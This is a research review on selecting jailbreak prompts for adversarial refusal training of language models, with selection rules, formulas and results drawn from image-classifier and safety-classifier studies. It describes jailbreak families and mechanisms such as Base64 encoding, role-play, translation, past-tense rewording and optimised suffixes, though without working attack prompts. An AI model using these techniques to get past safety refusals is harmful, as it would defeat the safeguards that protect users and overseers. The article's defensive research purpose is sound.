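# Choosing Which Adversarial Examples to Train On for Broad Refusal Robustness

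## How refusal training uses attacks, and the rules for choosing them

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, such as a request for working malware, while still answering harmless ones. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse. Developers collect jailbreaks from users and testers, or generate them with software, and train the model to refuse those too. This practice is called adversarial training because, in machine learning, an adversarial example is an input built to make a model fail.

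Developers can't train a model on every jailbreak, because there is no practical limit to the ways a request can be reworded and each example takes computing time. A model trained on many jailbreaks also often starts refusing innocent prompts that resemble them. Developers therefore select attacks from a larger pool. They might choose the attacks on which the model is most uncertain, a varied set, or the ones that succeed most often. Experiments are needed to show whether any of these methods works better than a random selection of the same size against techniques absent from the training data, but this is awkward to test.

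### What refusal training covers and what it misses

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) divides model training into three stages: pretraining on a large body of text, which gives the model its abilities; instruction fine-tuning, which makes it do as users ask; and safety fine-tuning, which makes it favour outputs that people consider safe. Refusal training happens in the last stage. In its simplest form, developers pair each harmful request with a refusal and adjust the model's weights until that refusal becomes probable. Other versions also train the model to make a bad response to the same request less probable.

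In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) describe an attacker who starts with a prompt P that the model refuses and submits an altered prompt P′. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to P. Some replies fall between refusal and success, such as when a model answers a garbled request for a bomb recipe by explaining how to make a bath bomb. The attack success rate is the share of attacks whose responses a human or automatic judge labels harmful. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a successful jailbreak as a failure of invariance: the surface of the prompt changes while the harmful intent stays the same, and the model no longer refuses. Jailbreaks that change the surface by the same technique form an attack family. Examples of families are role-play, translation into another language, and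 optimised suffixes, which are strings of odd-looking text that a search program tunes until the model complies.

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why changing a request's form can stop a model from refusing it, even when the model understands both versions. The first is that a model's objectives compete. If a prompt tells the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic yes, following instructions and continuing the text naturally both make it less likely to refuse. When they replaced the enthusiastic opening with "Hello!", the attack stopped working on GPT-4. The second reason, mismatched generalisation, bears more directly on the choice of training examples. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so the model can read some forms of request that it has never learned to refuse. Their clearest example was Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters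 and digits. GPT-4 had evidently learned the encoding in pretraining, and it answered encoded requests that it refused in plain English.

Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the prompts tested, including all 32 from the red-teaming sets of OpenAI and Anthropic. (Red teaming is the search, by people or by software, for inputs that make a model misbehave.) The developers had used such requests to inform their safety training, so only the wording was new to the models. Those models date from 2023, but the weakness has persisted. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) report in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that even adversarially trained models comply when someone puts a harmful request in the past tense or translates it.

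To study what happens inside a model in such a case, Jain and colleagues trained small models on an artificial language in which each input joins a task ("design") to a thing ("bomb" or "cycle"). They imitated mismatched generalisation by adding task words that had the same function as words in the safety data but never appeared there, as a French verb might be missing from real safety data. Safety fine-tuning sorted safe and unsafe inputs into separate clusters of internal activity, and the disguised unsafe inputs landed nearer the safe cluster. They checked the findings they could on Llama models and found the same pattern. If this picture holds generally, a model may represent a jailbreak from an uncovered family as clearly safe, so a selection rule that looks for inputs the model is uncertain about could miss it.

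### Adversarial training as a loop and as an objective

In practice, developers doing adversarial training attack the current model, collect the prompts that bypass its refusals, and train it to refuse them. Old attacks become less effective against the updated model, so developers repeat the process with new ones.

The mathematical form comes from work on image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

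$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which both come. The classifier's weights are $\theta$, and the loss $L$ increases as its answer gets worse. The attacker may add to the image any change $\delta$ from an allowed set $\mathcal{S}$, typically changes too small for a person to notice. The inner maximum represents the attack, which finds the allowed change that raises the loss most. Training is the outer minimum, where the weights are chosen to keep that highest loss small when averaged over images ($\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average).

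For language models Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, give the counterpart

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\tilde{x}\in\mathcal{A}(x)}r_\theta(x,\tilde{x})\Big],\qquad\text{where}\quad r_\theta(x,\tilde{x})=\sum_y h(x,y)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x}).$$

Now $x$ is a harmful request, $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the set of all prompts an attacker can make from it, and $\tilde{x}$ is one of those prompts. The model with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to $\tilde{x}$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})$. The function $h(x,y)$ equals 1 if the response complies with the original request and 0 if it does not. The sum $r_\theta(x,\tilde{x})$ is the average of $h$ over the model's responses, or the share of responses that comply. The objective takes the largest share that any prompt in $\mathcal{A}(x)$ produces and averages it over harmful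 requests, and the weights are chosen to minimize that average.

The second step of the loop usually replaces the outer minimum with something simpler. Developers write a refusal $\bar{y}$ for each attack and minimise $-\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(\bar{y}_t\mid\tilde{x},\bar{y}_{<t})$, which makes each word-piece $\bar{y}_t$ of the refusal more probable given the attack and the pieces before it. Akhondzadeh and colleagues point out that the model then learns to begin with a refusal, but learns little about what to do once a reply has begun by complying. A good set of attacks will not fix this by itself, because the problem is in the responses paired with them.

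A classifier that perfectly solves Mądry and colleagues' problem resists every change in the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$, but the guarantee does not cover changes outside it. For images, $\mathcal{S}$ can be defined by limiting the size of the change. For language, nobody can write down the corresponding set $\mathcal{A}(x)$, so developers use a finite pool of known attacks instead, and the objective leaves out any attack missing from the pool. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accordingly leaves open whether adversarial training ever "bottoms out" in a robust model or only fixes one easily found kind of attack. Hu and colleagues find a gap in the objective's average over prompts as well as in its maximum over attacks, because training lowers the loss on examples that cover the range of real prompts poorly.

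The language-model objective also has no term for harmless requests, so a model that refuses everything achieves a perfect score of zero. Akhondzadeh and colleagues add a separate term that keeps the model close to its former behaviour on ordinary prompts, and most practical methods need something similar.

### Rules for choosing

Suppose a developer has a pool of $n$ attacks and can train on only $k$ of them. The rules for choosing those $k$ come mostly from active learning, the study of which examples to label when labels cost money. These rules fit refusal training imperfectly. A hospital that wants to train a classifier on scans must pay a doctor for each label, but a developer already knows that the right response to a jailbreak is to refuse. For the developer, the benefits of choosing well are shorter training and fewer unwanted side effects.

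**Uncertainty sampling** takes the examples on which the current model is least sure of its decision. Bahri, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Margin All You Need?*, set out the common measures. If $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that a classifier gives to class $c$ for input $x$, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are its most probable and second most probable classes, then

$$\text{Margin}(x)=p(c_1\mid x)-p(c_2\mid x),\qquad \text{Entropy}(x)=-\sum_c p(c\mid x)\log p(c\mid x).$$

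The rule selects the $k$ inputs with the smallest margin or the largest entropy. Refusal has only two classes, comply and refuse, so if $q$ is the probability that the model complies, the margin is $|2q-1|$ and the entropy is $-q\log q-(1-q)\log(1-q)$. Both measures therefore rank prompts identically, with those closest to $q=\tfrac12$ at the top. A chatbot has no output marked "refuse", so $q$ has to be estimated, for instance by sampling many responses and counting how many comply.

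Selecting attacks by uncertainty becomes a problem when $k$ is large. Using simulated data, Jiang and Gupta (2019) show in *Minimum-Margin Active Learning* that the chosen points cluster in a narrow band along the model's current decision boundary, which may be in the wrong place, and that a larger pool makes the clustering worse. For example, a thousand variants of one role-play script could all sit near $q=\tfrac12$ and use up the budget. Google DeepMind also warns that standard active-learning algorithms often fail to find adversarial failures and may need modification. This is consistent with Jain and colleagues' observation that jailbreaks can resemble safe prompts in the model's internal representations.

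**Core-set selection** ignores the model's doubts and looks for a small subset that represents the whole pool. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, treat this as the k-centre problem:

$$\min_{s:\,|s|\le k}\;\max_i\;\min_{j\in s}\Delta(x_i,x_j).$$

The set $s$ holds the chosen examples, and $\Delta$ measures the distance between two examples in the network's internal representation (its embedding). For each example in the pool, take the distance to the nearest chosen one; the largest of these distances is the covering radius, and the aim is to make it small. An exact solution is computationally hard, so a greedy procedure stands in. Start from the examples already chosen, add the example farthest from all of them,

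$$u=\arg\max_{i\notin s}\;\min_{j\in s}\Delta(x_i,x_j),$$

and repeat until the budget runs out. The resulting radius is never more than twice the best possible one.

Sener and Savarese also proved a bound that explains why a small radius should help. If the model fits the chosen examples perfectly and its loss changes smoothly from one input to the next, then its average loss over the whole pool is at most a term proportional to the covering radius plus a term that shrinks as the pool grows. An extra example therefore improves the bound only if it reduces the radius. The proof is for image networks and inputs from the same source as the pool. The method also depends on the choice of $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ uses an embedding that groups prompts by topic, the chosen prompts will cover different topics, such as poison and fraud, but they might all use the same disguise.

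**Clustering followed by uncertainty** tries to get both advantages. The developer groups the pool by distance and then takes the least certain prompt of each group, the one with the smallest margin in cluster $C_m$:

$$x_m=\arg\min_{x\in C_m}\text{Margin}(x).$$

As Bahri and colleagues describe it, Cluster-Margin, a version made for batches of 100,000 or more examples, works the other way round by first gathering more low-margin candidates than it needs. It then goes through their clusters from smallest to largest, drawing one candidate at random from each, and repeats this with the clusters that still have candidates until the batch is full. Starting with the small clusters lets rare kinds of example into the batch before common ones can fill it.

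More sophisticated selection rules have not reliably outperformed simple ones. Bahri and colleagues tested these rules and many others on 69 tabular datasets. In their medium-sized setting, which began with 100 labelled examples and added 50 per round, plain margin sampling beat random choice on all 38 datasets where the two differed significantly after three rounds. It also beat the core-set rule on all 36 datasets where those two differed significantly. The gain over random choice was about 1 to 3%. These results are decent evidence for selecting examples by uncertainty when batches are small and the model retrains after each one. They provide little evidence about jailbreaks from a new family, because the test examples came from the same data as the pool.

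**Hardest-first selection** takes the attacks that succeed most often. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, define the hardness of a prompt as the share of the model's own responses that judges label harmful. With $K$ sampled responses $y_1,\dots,y_K$ to an attack $\tilde{x}$ on request $x$,

$$\hat{h}(\tilde{x})=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}h(x,y_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 if at least two of three automatic judges call the response harmful. They keep only prompts with $0<\hat{h}<1$. A prompt that never works leaves nothing to learn, and one that always works yields no safe response of the model's own to train towards.

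This formula is a sampled estimate of the innermost average in the adversarial training objective. Choosing the prompts with the largest $\hat{h}$ therefore approximates the inner maximum over a finite pool, and of all the rules it follows most directly from the objective. Like the objective, it ignores anything outside the pool. It is also similar to uncertainty sampling. If $\hat{h}$ is the estimate of $q$, the two rules rank prompts in the same order when hardness is below one half and differ only above that. In Gupta and colleagues' pools, half of the prompts scored below roughly 0.1, well within the range where the rules agree.

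### The order of the examples

A rule for choosing says which $k$ attacks go into training. An order says when each of them arrives. A curriculum is a planned order, usually from easy to hard, which here means arranging the chosen attacks so that

$$\hat{h}(\tilde{x}_{(1)})\le\hat{h}(\tilde{x}_{(2)})\le\dots\le\hat{h}(\tilde{x}_{(k)}).$$

The hope is that easy cases establish a pattern that harder ones then refine. Hardest-first ordering reverses the inequalities. In both orderings, the scores describe the model at the time they were measured, so they become outdated as training changes the model.

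The choice of training prompts is easy to confuse with their order, because if training stops early, the order determines which prompts the model sees. Gupta and colleagues compared training on the hardest half of a pool of prompts with training on a random half, pairing every prompt with the same safe response. But they presented the hard prompts from hardest to easiest and the random ones in random order. They attribute any difference between the resulting models to which prompts each had seen, but it could also come from the order. Shuffling both halves would isolate the effect of choice, and training twice on the same half in different orders would isolate the effect of order.

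### Six prompts and a budget of three

A toy example shows how the rules differ. Suppose the pool holds six jailbreaks from three families, A, B and C, and the developer can train on three of the six. Each prompt has a measured hardness, which also serves as the probability $q$ that the model complies, and a position on a two-dimensional map of the model's embedding. Distance on the map is straight-line distance.

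| Prompt | Position | Hardness | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| A2 | (0, 1) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| A3 | (1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| B1 | (6, 0) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| B2 | (6, 1) | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| C1 | (0, 8) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.88 |

Uncertainty sampling selects A1, A2 and C1, the three prompts with the smallest margins. It selects nothing from family B, whose members lie 6 units from the nearest chosen prompt. Hardest-first selection picks A3, A1 and A2, which make up all of family A, and C1 lies 7 units away. The two rules differ most clearly on A3. This attack succeeds nine times in ten, so it ranks first for hardness, but the model's wrong decision therefore has a fairly large margin, and uncertainty sampling does not select it.

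Suppose greedy k-centre selection starts from A1. It first adds C1, the farthest prompt from A1, at distance 8. It then adds B2, which is $\sqrt{37}\approx6.08$ from A1, slightly farther than B1 at 6. The resulting set includes a prompt from every family and reduces the covering radius to 1, but the model already refuses one of the three prompts 95% of the time. Choosing the most uncertain prompt from each cluster instead gives A1, B1 and C1, which has the same radius and a slightly more useful prompt from family B.

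Random choice covers all three families 30% of the time here, while hardest-first selection never does. There are 20 ways to draw three prompts from six, and 6 of them contain one prompt from each family.

The set A1, B1, C1 would be ordered B1, C1, A1 from easy to hard and A1, C1, B1 from hard to easy. Both schedules contain the same examples, but if training stopped after two of them, the first schedule would have left out family A and the second family B.

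### What a fair test needs

Only an experiment that withholds whole families can show which set makes the better model. Suppose a fourth family, D, is absent from the pool and has a prompt at (6, 8). Under both uncertainty sampling and the k-centre rule, the nearest chosen prompt is C1, 6 units away. The k-centre set covers the pool far better but is no closer to D, the family that matters here, and a test on fresh examples of A, B and C would not reveal this.

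The cleanest test design leaves out each attack family in turn. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) does this for a detector of prompts that try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. Each round excludes one of four attack families from both training and validation and uses it only for testing. Excluding it from validation matters because developers who tune settings on a family have in effect trained on it.

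Public collections make it hard to keep training and test attacks separate. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, two widely used sets of jailbreak prompts, share a source of real user conversations, so training on one and testing on the other is not a test on unseen material. To test a jailbreak detector more strictly, *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) cut WildJailbreak down to 412 prompts that share little wording with the training set and use strategies absent from it. The detector's score dropped modestly. Pooled results can also hide poor performance on unseen attacks. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), for example, tests on a mixture of seen and unseen jailbreaks.

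Withholding attack families from training made surprisingly little difference for at least one defence. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) rescales a small selection of a model's attention heads (the components that pass information between words). A version trained only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, against 96.6% for a version trained on plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and optimised suffixes. Over-refusal was about 10% in both. A selection rule can help only if the choice of examples affects the results, which a comparison with random selection can test.

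The random selection should come from the same pool and contain the same number of attacks, and the model trained on it should start from the same saved weights and be trained in the same way. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave identical safety data to 150 models of a billion parameters each. When two models came from the same pretraining run and differed only in the order of the later training examples, their refusal failures on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.984. When the models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation fell to 0.811. The most effective attack template was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run and 27% of pairs that didn't. These results suggest that an attack's difficulty depends on both the prompt and the model, so a list of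 the hardest attacks on one model is only a partial guide to the hardest attacks on another.

A single comparison between selection rules can mislead, even when both runs start from the same checkpoint. In the same study, the random order of the later training examples accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how often models broke. A rule that wins by two points in one run may have won because of a favorable example order. Running each rule several times, ideally from several base models, addresses this problem but takes much more compute.

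Selection rules should also be compared at equal rates of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, often because they look like jailbreaks. A rule that halves the attack success rate but doubles over-refusal may have only made the model more likely to refuse long role-play prompts, without improving its ability to recognize harm. Developers can vary the share of harmless prompts in the training mix until both models refuse the same proportion of harmless test prompts, then compare attack success. The test should include many harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. The consistency-training study used 86 from one source and 105 from another. With 105 prompts and a true refusal rate of 30%, chance alone gives a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, large enough to hide many of the differences the test is meant to find.

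Even a test that meets all these conditions uses a fixed list of attacks. An adaptive attacker is a harder test, because they can watch how the trained model responds and keep searching for attacks its training didn't cover.

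## Core sets and difficulty schedules in image classifiers

Researchers first developed selective adversarial training on image classifiers. In Mądry and colleagues' method, the developer attacks every training image again on each pass through the data (an epoch), and each attack takes several gradient computations. Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning*, put the computation required at up to thirty times that of ordinary training. Some researchers introduced schedules that begin with weak attacks, mainly to make training more successful. Others tried to reduce the computation by attacking fewer images.

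### Starting with weak attacks

The standard attack on an image classifier is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, write one step of it as

$$x^{(i+1)}=\Omega\Big(x^{(i)}+\frac{\epsilon}{k}\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{(i)},y)\Big).$$

The gradient shows which way to change each pixel to raise the loss, and the sign function turns it into a step of fixed size, up or down. The function $\Omega$ keeps every pixel within the valid brightness range. After $k$ steps, no pixel has changed by more than $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, that limit is usually 8 brightness levels out of 255. Taking more steps usually produces a more damaging change, so a developer can set the strength of the attack by choosing $k$.

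Cai and colleagues start with unaltered images ($k=0$) and train until accuracy on held-out images, under every strength used so far, has not improved for ten epochs. They then return to the best weights and raise $k$ by one, repeating this up to $k=7$ for CIFAR-10 and $k=10$ for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

The schedule did not work by itself, because the models lost their robustness to weaker attacks as they trained on stronger ones. On SVHN, one network's accuracy against six-step attacks was almost 100% after lesson 7 but fell below 10% during lesson 9. Cai and colleagues therefore filled each training batch with equal shares of adversarial examples from every attack strength used so far. They also rounded each pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before classifying the image, which leaves an attacker fewer altered images to choose from.

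The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that one of their networks classified correctly under every attack they tried. The attacks included PGD with up to 100 steps, a slower optimisation attack, and others built on substitute models.

| Training | Without rounding | With rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.2% | 47.0% |
| Curriculum | 41.4% | 61.3% |
| Mixed strengths, no curriculum | 33.8% | 35.3% |
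| Curriculum and mixed strengths | 1.2% | 69.3% |

The full method beats standard training by 23 points, but the curriculum alone does worse than standard training. The model that scored 1.2% had 73% accuracy against attacks of up to seven steps, the strongest in its training, but lost nearly all of it when the test added longer PGD runs and the other kinds of attack. Cai and colleagues conclude that it had overfitted to PGD at the strengths used in training.

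The good result depended on rounding, which can hide the gradients that an attack follows, so some of the gain may come from weaker attacks at test time. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a later test by other researchers that was much less favourable to the curriculum. The curriculum scored 46.1% against 20-step PGD, compared with 45.8% for standard training. It did worse than standard training against the optimisation attack, at 42.3% to 46.8%, and was ten points worse on unaltered images.

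Zhang and colleagues saw a different problem in standard training. By its last steps, PGD can push a picture of a cat deep into the region where the network represents dogs. Training the network to answer "cat" there distorts the boundary between the two classes. Their friendly adversarial training uses the mildest attack that still works:

$$\tilde{x}=\arg\min_{x'\in\mathcal{B}_\epsilon[x]}L(\theta,x',y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta,x',y)-\min_{c}L(\theta,x',c)\ge\rho.$$

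The set $\mathcal{B}_\epsilon[x]$ holds all images within $\epsilon$ of the original. The condition requires the classifier to score some wrong class $c$ higher than the right answer $y$ by at least a margin $\rho$. In practice, PGD stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, or up to three steps later. As the network improves, PGD needs more steps to cause a mistake, so nobody has to plan a difficulty schedule.

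Friendly attacks mostly improved accuracy on ordinary images. Zhang and colleagues added them to TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises the model when an attack changes its output. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images rose from 84.9% to 86.6%, while accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 56.6% to 56.0%. When they doubled the change allowed during training, accuracy was 84.4% on unaltered images and 57.1% under attack. A comparable gain for a chatbot would be fewer refusals of harmless requests at about the same attack success rate. That would be useful, but these tests used only small pixel changes like those the models had trained on.

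### Selecting images by their gradients

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2021), in *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond*, kept the attack as it was and reduced the number of images. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Train on attacked versions of all the images for a while, so that the model's gradients become informative.
2. Attack every image in the training set using the current model.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for each attacked image, which is the change in weights that the image calls for.
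4. Find a small weighted set of images whose combined gradient is close to that of the full set.
5. Train only on this core set, attacking its images afresh each time, and return to step 2 after a fixed number of epochs (20 in most of their runs).

Step 4 solves

$$\min_{S\subseteq V,\,\gamma}\;\Big\|\sum_{i\in V}\nabla_\theta\Phi_i-\sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j\nabla_\theta\Phi_j\Big\|,$$

where $V$ is the full training set, $S$ is the core set, $\Phi_i$ is the loss on image $i$ under attack, and $\gamma_j$ is the weight on a chosen image. Suppose three images have gradient $(1,0)$ and a fourth has $(0,1)$, for a total of $(3,1)$. One of the three with weight 3, together with the fourth with weight 1, reproduces the total exactly. The same two images without weights give $(1,1)$, which would pull the model in a different direction.

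Dolatabadi and colleagues approximated the solution with two existing greedy algorithms, CRAIG and GradMatch. CRAIG searches for a subset such that every image has a gradient similar to that of some image in the subset. It resembles k-centre selection but minimises the sum of the distances rather than the largest one. GradMatch repeatedly adds the example that best accounts for the remaining error, then refits the examples' weights. To save more time, the researchers used gradients from only the network's last layer and selected whole batches of images.

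Both algorithms were designed for ordinary training, where the loss on an image is a simple function of the weights. Under attack, the loss is a maximum over all allowed changes to the image, and the worst change shifts when the weights do. Danskin's theorem (1967) shows that if one change is uniquely the worst, the gradient of this maximum equals the ordinary gradient with that change held fixed. A developer can therefore generate the attack, freeze it, and compute the gradient as usual. In practice this is an approximation, because the theorem assumes a smoother function than most neural networks provide and PGD finds only an approximately worst change.

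In an extended version, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022), in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, explain why a good match should help. For a convex loss and a suitable step size they prove that

$$E_T\le\Delta\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}+\bar{\Gamma}\Big).$$

Here $E_T$ is the gap in loss $L$, over the full attacked training set, between the best model found in $T$ steps and the best possible weights $\theta^*$. The constant $\Delta$ limits how far the weights can be from $\theta^*$, and $\sigma$ limits how quickly the loss changes. Longer training shrinks the first term in the brackets, but only better selection reduces the second, $\bar{\Gamma}$, which is the average mismatch between the two gradients. The bound assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have, so it motivates the method but does not guarantee its performance.

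### A saving in cost

The results below are for the smaller networks, using GradMatch. Each pair lists full training first and the core set second. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a PGD attack like the one used in training.

| Data and training method | Core-set size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 50% | 85.4 → 83.1 | 44.2 → 41.5 | 344 → 179 |
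| CIFAR-10, PGD | 50% | 83.1 → 80.7 | 41.4 → 45.2 | 293 → 148 |
| SVHN, PGD | 30% | 95.3 → 95.6 | 53.0 → 50.4 | 389 → 126 |

Training ran two to three times faster and usually lost two or three points of accuracy. Dolatabadi and colleagues also compared GradMatch with random subsets in the TRADES setting. Models trained on the GradMatch subsets made fewer errors under attack at every subset size they tried.

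The rise in robust accuracy in the second row may come from less training rather than from selection. In the extended experiments, a larger network trained with PGD on all of CIFAR-10 reached 45.5% robust accuracy in 2,713 minutes, while training on the core set reached 42.2% in 1,364 minutes. When Dolatabadi and colleagues instead kept all the data and halved the number of epochs, the network reached 48.9% in 1,024 minutes, with higher clean accuracy than the core set gave. Combining the core set with fewer epochs reduced the time to 523 minutes and kept robust accuracy at 49.0%, but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points.

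In their 2021 experiments, Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested models on types of attack absent from training. They trained the models with a perceptual attack, which limits how different an image looks, as measured by another neural network, and so allows a wider range of changes than a limit on each pixel. The unseen attacks bent the image, shifted its colours or made small pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy against these attacks was 48.0% after full training and 46.1% with a 40% GradMatch core set. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, both methods averaged 53.2%, and the core set halved the training time.

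The ImageNet averages are equal, but the individual results differ greatly. With the core set, accuracy against the bending attack rose from 19.3% to 35.8%, but accuracy fell against each of the other four attacks and by four points on clean images. Dolatabadi and colleagues did not report results for a random subset of equal size against these attacks, so the gain against bending could come from the choice of images or from training on fewer of them.

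These results show that training on a core set takes less compute, but they show no increase in the range of attacks the model resists. The method's design makes this likely, because a perfect core set has the same gradient as the full set and would produce the same model, with the same resistance to new attacks. The perceptual attack was the design choice that could broaden protection, and it was also used in training on the full set.

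### Later comparisons with random selection

Kaufmann and colleagues tested a simpler method, which removes images once, early in training, according to their loss. When they removed 60% of CIFAR-10 at random, the model reached 33.5% accuracy under a strong set of attacks. When they instead split the removed 60% equally between the highest-loss and lowest-loss images, accuracy was 25.3%. Both figures are averages over 30 runs, so this is one of the better-supported comparisons. On MNIST, an easier set of handwritten digits, the loss-based rule did better than random removal, but its results varied widely between runs. Further tests on CIFAR-10 showed that removing low-loss images, which the model already handles well, did the most harm.

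*Large-Scale Dataset Pruning in Adversarial Training through Data Importance Extrapolation* (2024) states that there is little research on data selection in adversarial training and that core-set selection does not scale efficiently to large datasets.

Ramesh, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *The Easy Path to Robustness*, took up the case for easy images. They score an image by the average size of its input gradient over $N$ epochs of training,

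$$\text{AIGN}(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\nabla_x L(\theta_i,x,y)\big\|_2,$$

and keep the images with the lowest scores. A low score means that small changes to the picture barely affected the loss. These images tend to be typical of their class and far from the decision boundary. Under TRADES training, with 20% of the images, this rule reached 38.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 36.3% for random selection. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it reached 19.9% against 14.1%. It won at every size on both datasets, but lost by a point on a 100-class subset of ImageNet when it kept 40% of the images.

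Gradient matching did less well in the same experiments. Ramesh and colleagues ran Dolatabadi and colleagues' method with CRAIG, choosing a new core set every 20 epochs. On CIFAR-10 it clearly beat their random baseline at the smaller core set sizes. On CIFAR-100 it did worse than random selection at 20%, 40% and 60% of the data, scoring 17.5% against 22.4% at the 60% size. They left out the initial training on all the images, which the original method relies on, so this tests the selection rule more than the full procedure. They also tried k-centre selection in training without attacks. In all eight comparisons, the resulting models were less accurate under a very weak attack than models trained on randomly selected data.

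None of these later studies tested attack types absent from training. They suggest that how much a selection rule outperforms random selection depends heavily on the dataset, even when the test attack type was used in training.

### Where the comparison with jailbreaks breaks down

A developer could apply gradient matching to a language model by computing the gradient of the refusal loss for each attack and searching for a small set that reproduces the total. That total could combine different kinds of attack, whereas the image methods choose which pictures to attack and then run the same attack on all of them. The nearest equivalent is choosing which harmful requests to disguise with one jailbreak generator. Choosing among attack families such as role-play, translation and optimised suffixes is a different problem, and a family with no examples in the pool adds nothing to the gradient that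 the core set tries to match.

The image methods also depend on the attack being a small change. Cai and colleagues define an adversarial example as one close enough to the original to have the same correct label, so an altered image of a cat should still be classified as "cat". A jailbreak can replace every word of a request, and no distance limit guarantees that the new prompt still asks for something harmful, so someone has to check it before pairing it with a refusal. Danskin's theorem is also less helpful for jailbreaks, because PGD searches the whole allowed region around an image, if imperfectly, whereas a generator that writes only role-plays may never get close to the worst prompt an attacker could write.

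Difficulty schedules need a scale of attack strength, and counting steps can't put a translation attack and a role-play attack on the same scale. Developers can instead measure how often each prompt succeeds, or get an easy-to-hard order by retraining the target model between rounds of attack. Friendly training would be possible in principle, using the mildest rewording that gets past a refusal. But developers would have to sample and judge replies to each candidate rewording, whereas they can check an image classifier for a mistake in a single pass.

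The advantage of easy images may not carry over to jailbreaks either. Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that many high-loss images are outliers or have wrong labels, which would make them poor training material. A jailbreak that succeeds nine times in ten can still have a clear correct response, so the image results are weak evidence against training on the hardest jailbreaks.

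## Uncertain, core-set and clustered selection tested on safety data

Researchers have tried the same selection rules on text about dangerous subjects, which is closer to refusal training than photographs are. Some trained classifiers that assign messages to categories such as self-harm or hate speech. Developers use these classifiers to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Others trained the chatbot itself, adding a small number of selected safety examples to its training data.

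### Four selections from the same Reddit posts

Hassan, Sicilia and Alikhani (2024), in *Active Learning for Robust and Representative LLM Generation in Safety-Critical Scenarios*, compared random selection with uncertain, core-set and clustered selection. They wanted a classifier for situations that a general-purpose chatbot should handle with care. Its six categories were self-harm, medical advice, legal advice, financial advice, non-medical emergencies such as fires and crimes, and harmless posts.

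They collected about 14,000 posts from 15 Reddit forums. Two graduate students labelled 150 random posts to train a starting model, another 150 for development and 2,700 for testing, which left about 11,000 to choose from. Each method then went through five rounds:

1. The method picks 20 posts from the pool.
2. A person labels them.
3. GPT-3.5 writes five variations of each post, with instructions to keep the meaning within the same category. "What is this rash?" might become "Is this skin reddening normal?"
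4. The classifier trains again on everything collected so far.

Uncertain selection ranked posts by entropy, and clustered selection took the same number of high-entropy posts from each group of similar posts. By the end, every method had 100 human labels and 500 generated variations, in addition to the 150 starting posts they all shared.

Hassan and colleagues used a small language model, bert-base-cased, to compute the uncertainty scores. They then trained it and four similar models on each of the four sets. Including the other models was a useful check, because examples that one model is uncertain about may have no special value for training another.

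### How a method can miss every emergency

The four methods collected quite different examples. The counts below include the generated variations.

| Category | Random | Uncertain | Core set | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 96 | 116 | 66 | 115 |
| Medical advice | 180 | 88 | 115 | 121 |
| Legal advice | 84 | 90 | 137 | 87 |
| Financial advice | 84 | 112 | 90 | 94 |
| Emergency | 12 | 24 | 0 | 30 |
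| Not harmful | 144 | 170 | 192 | 153 |

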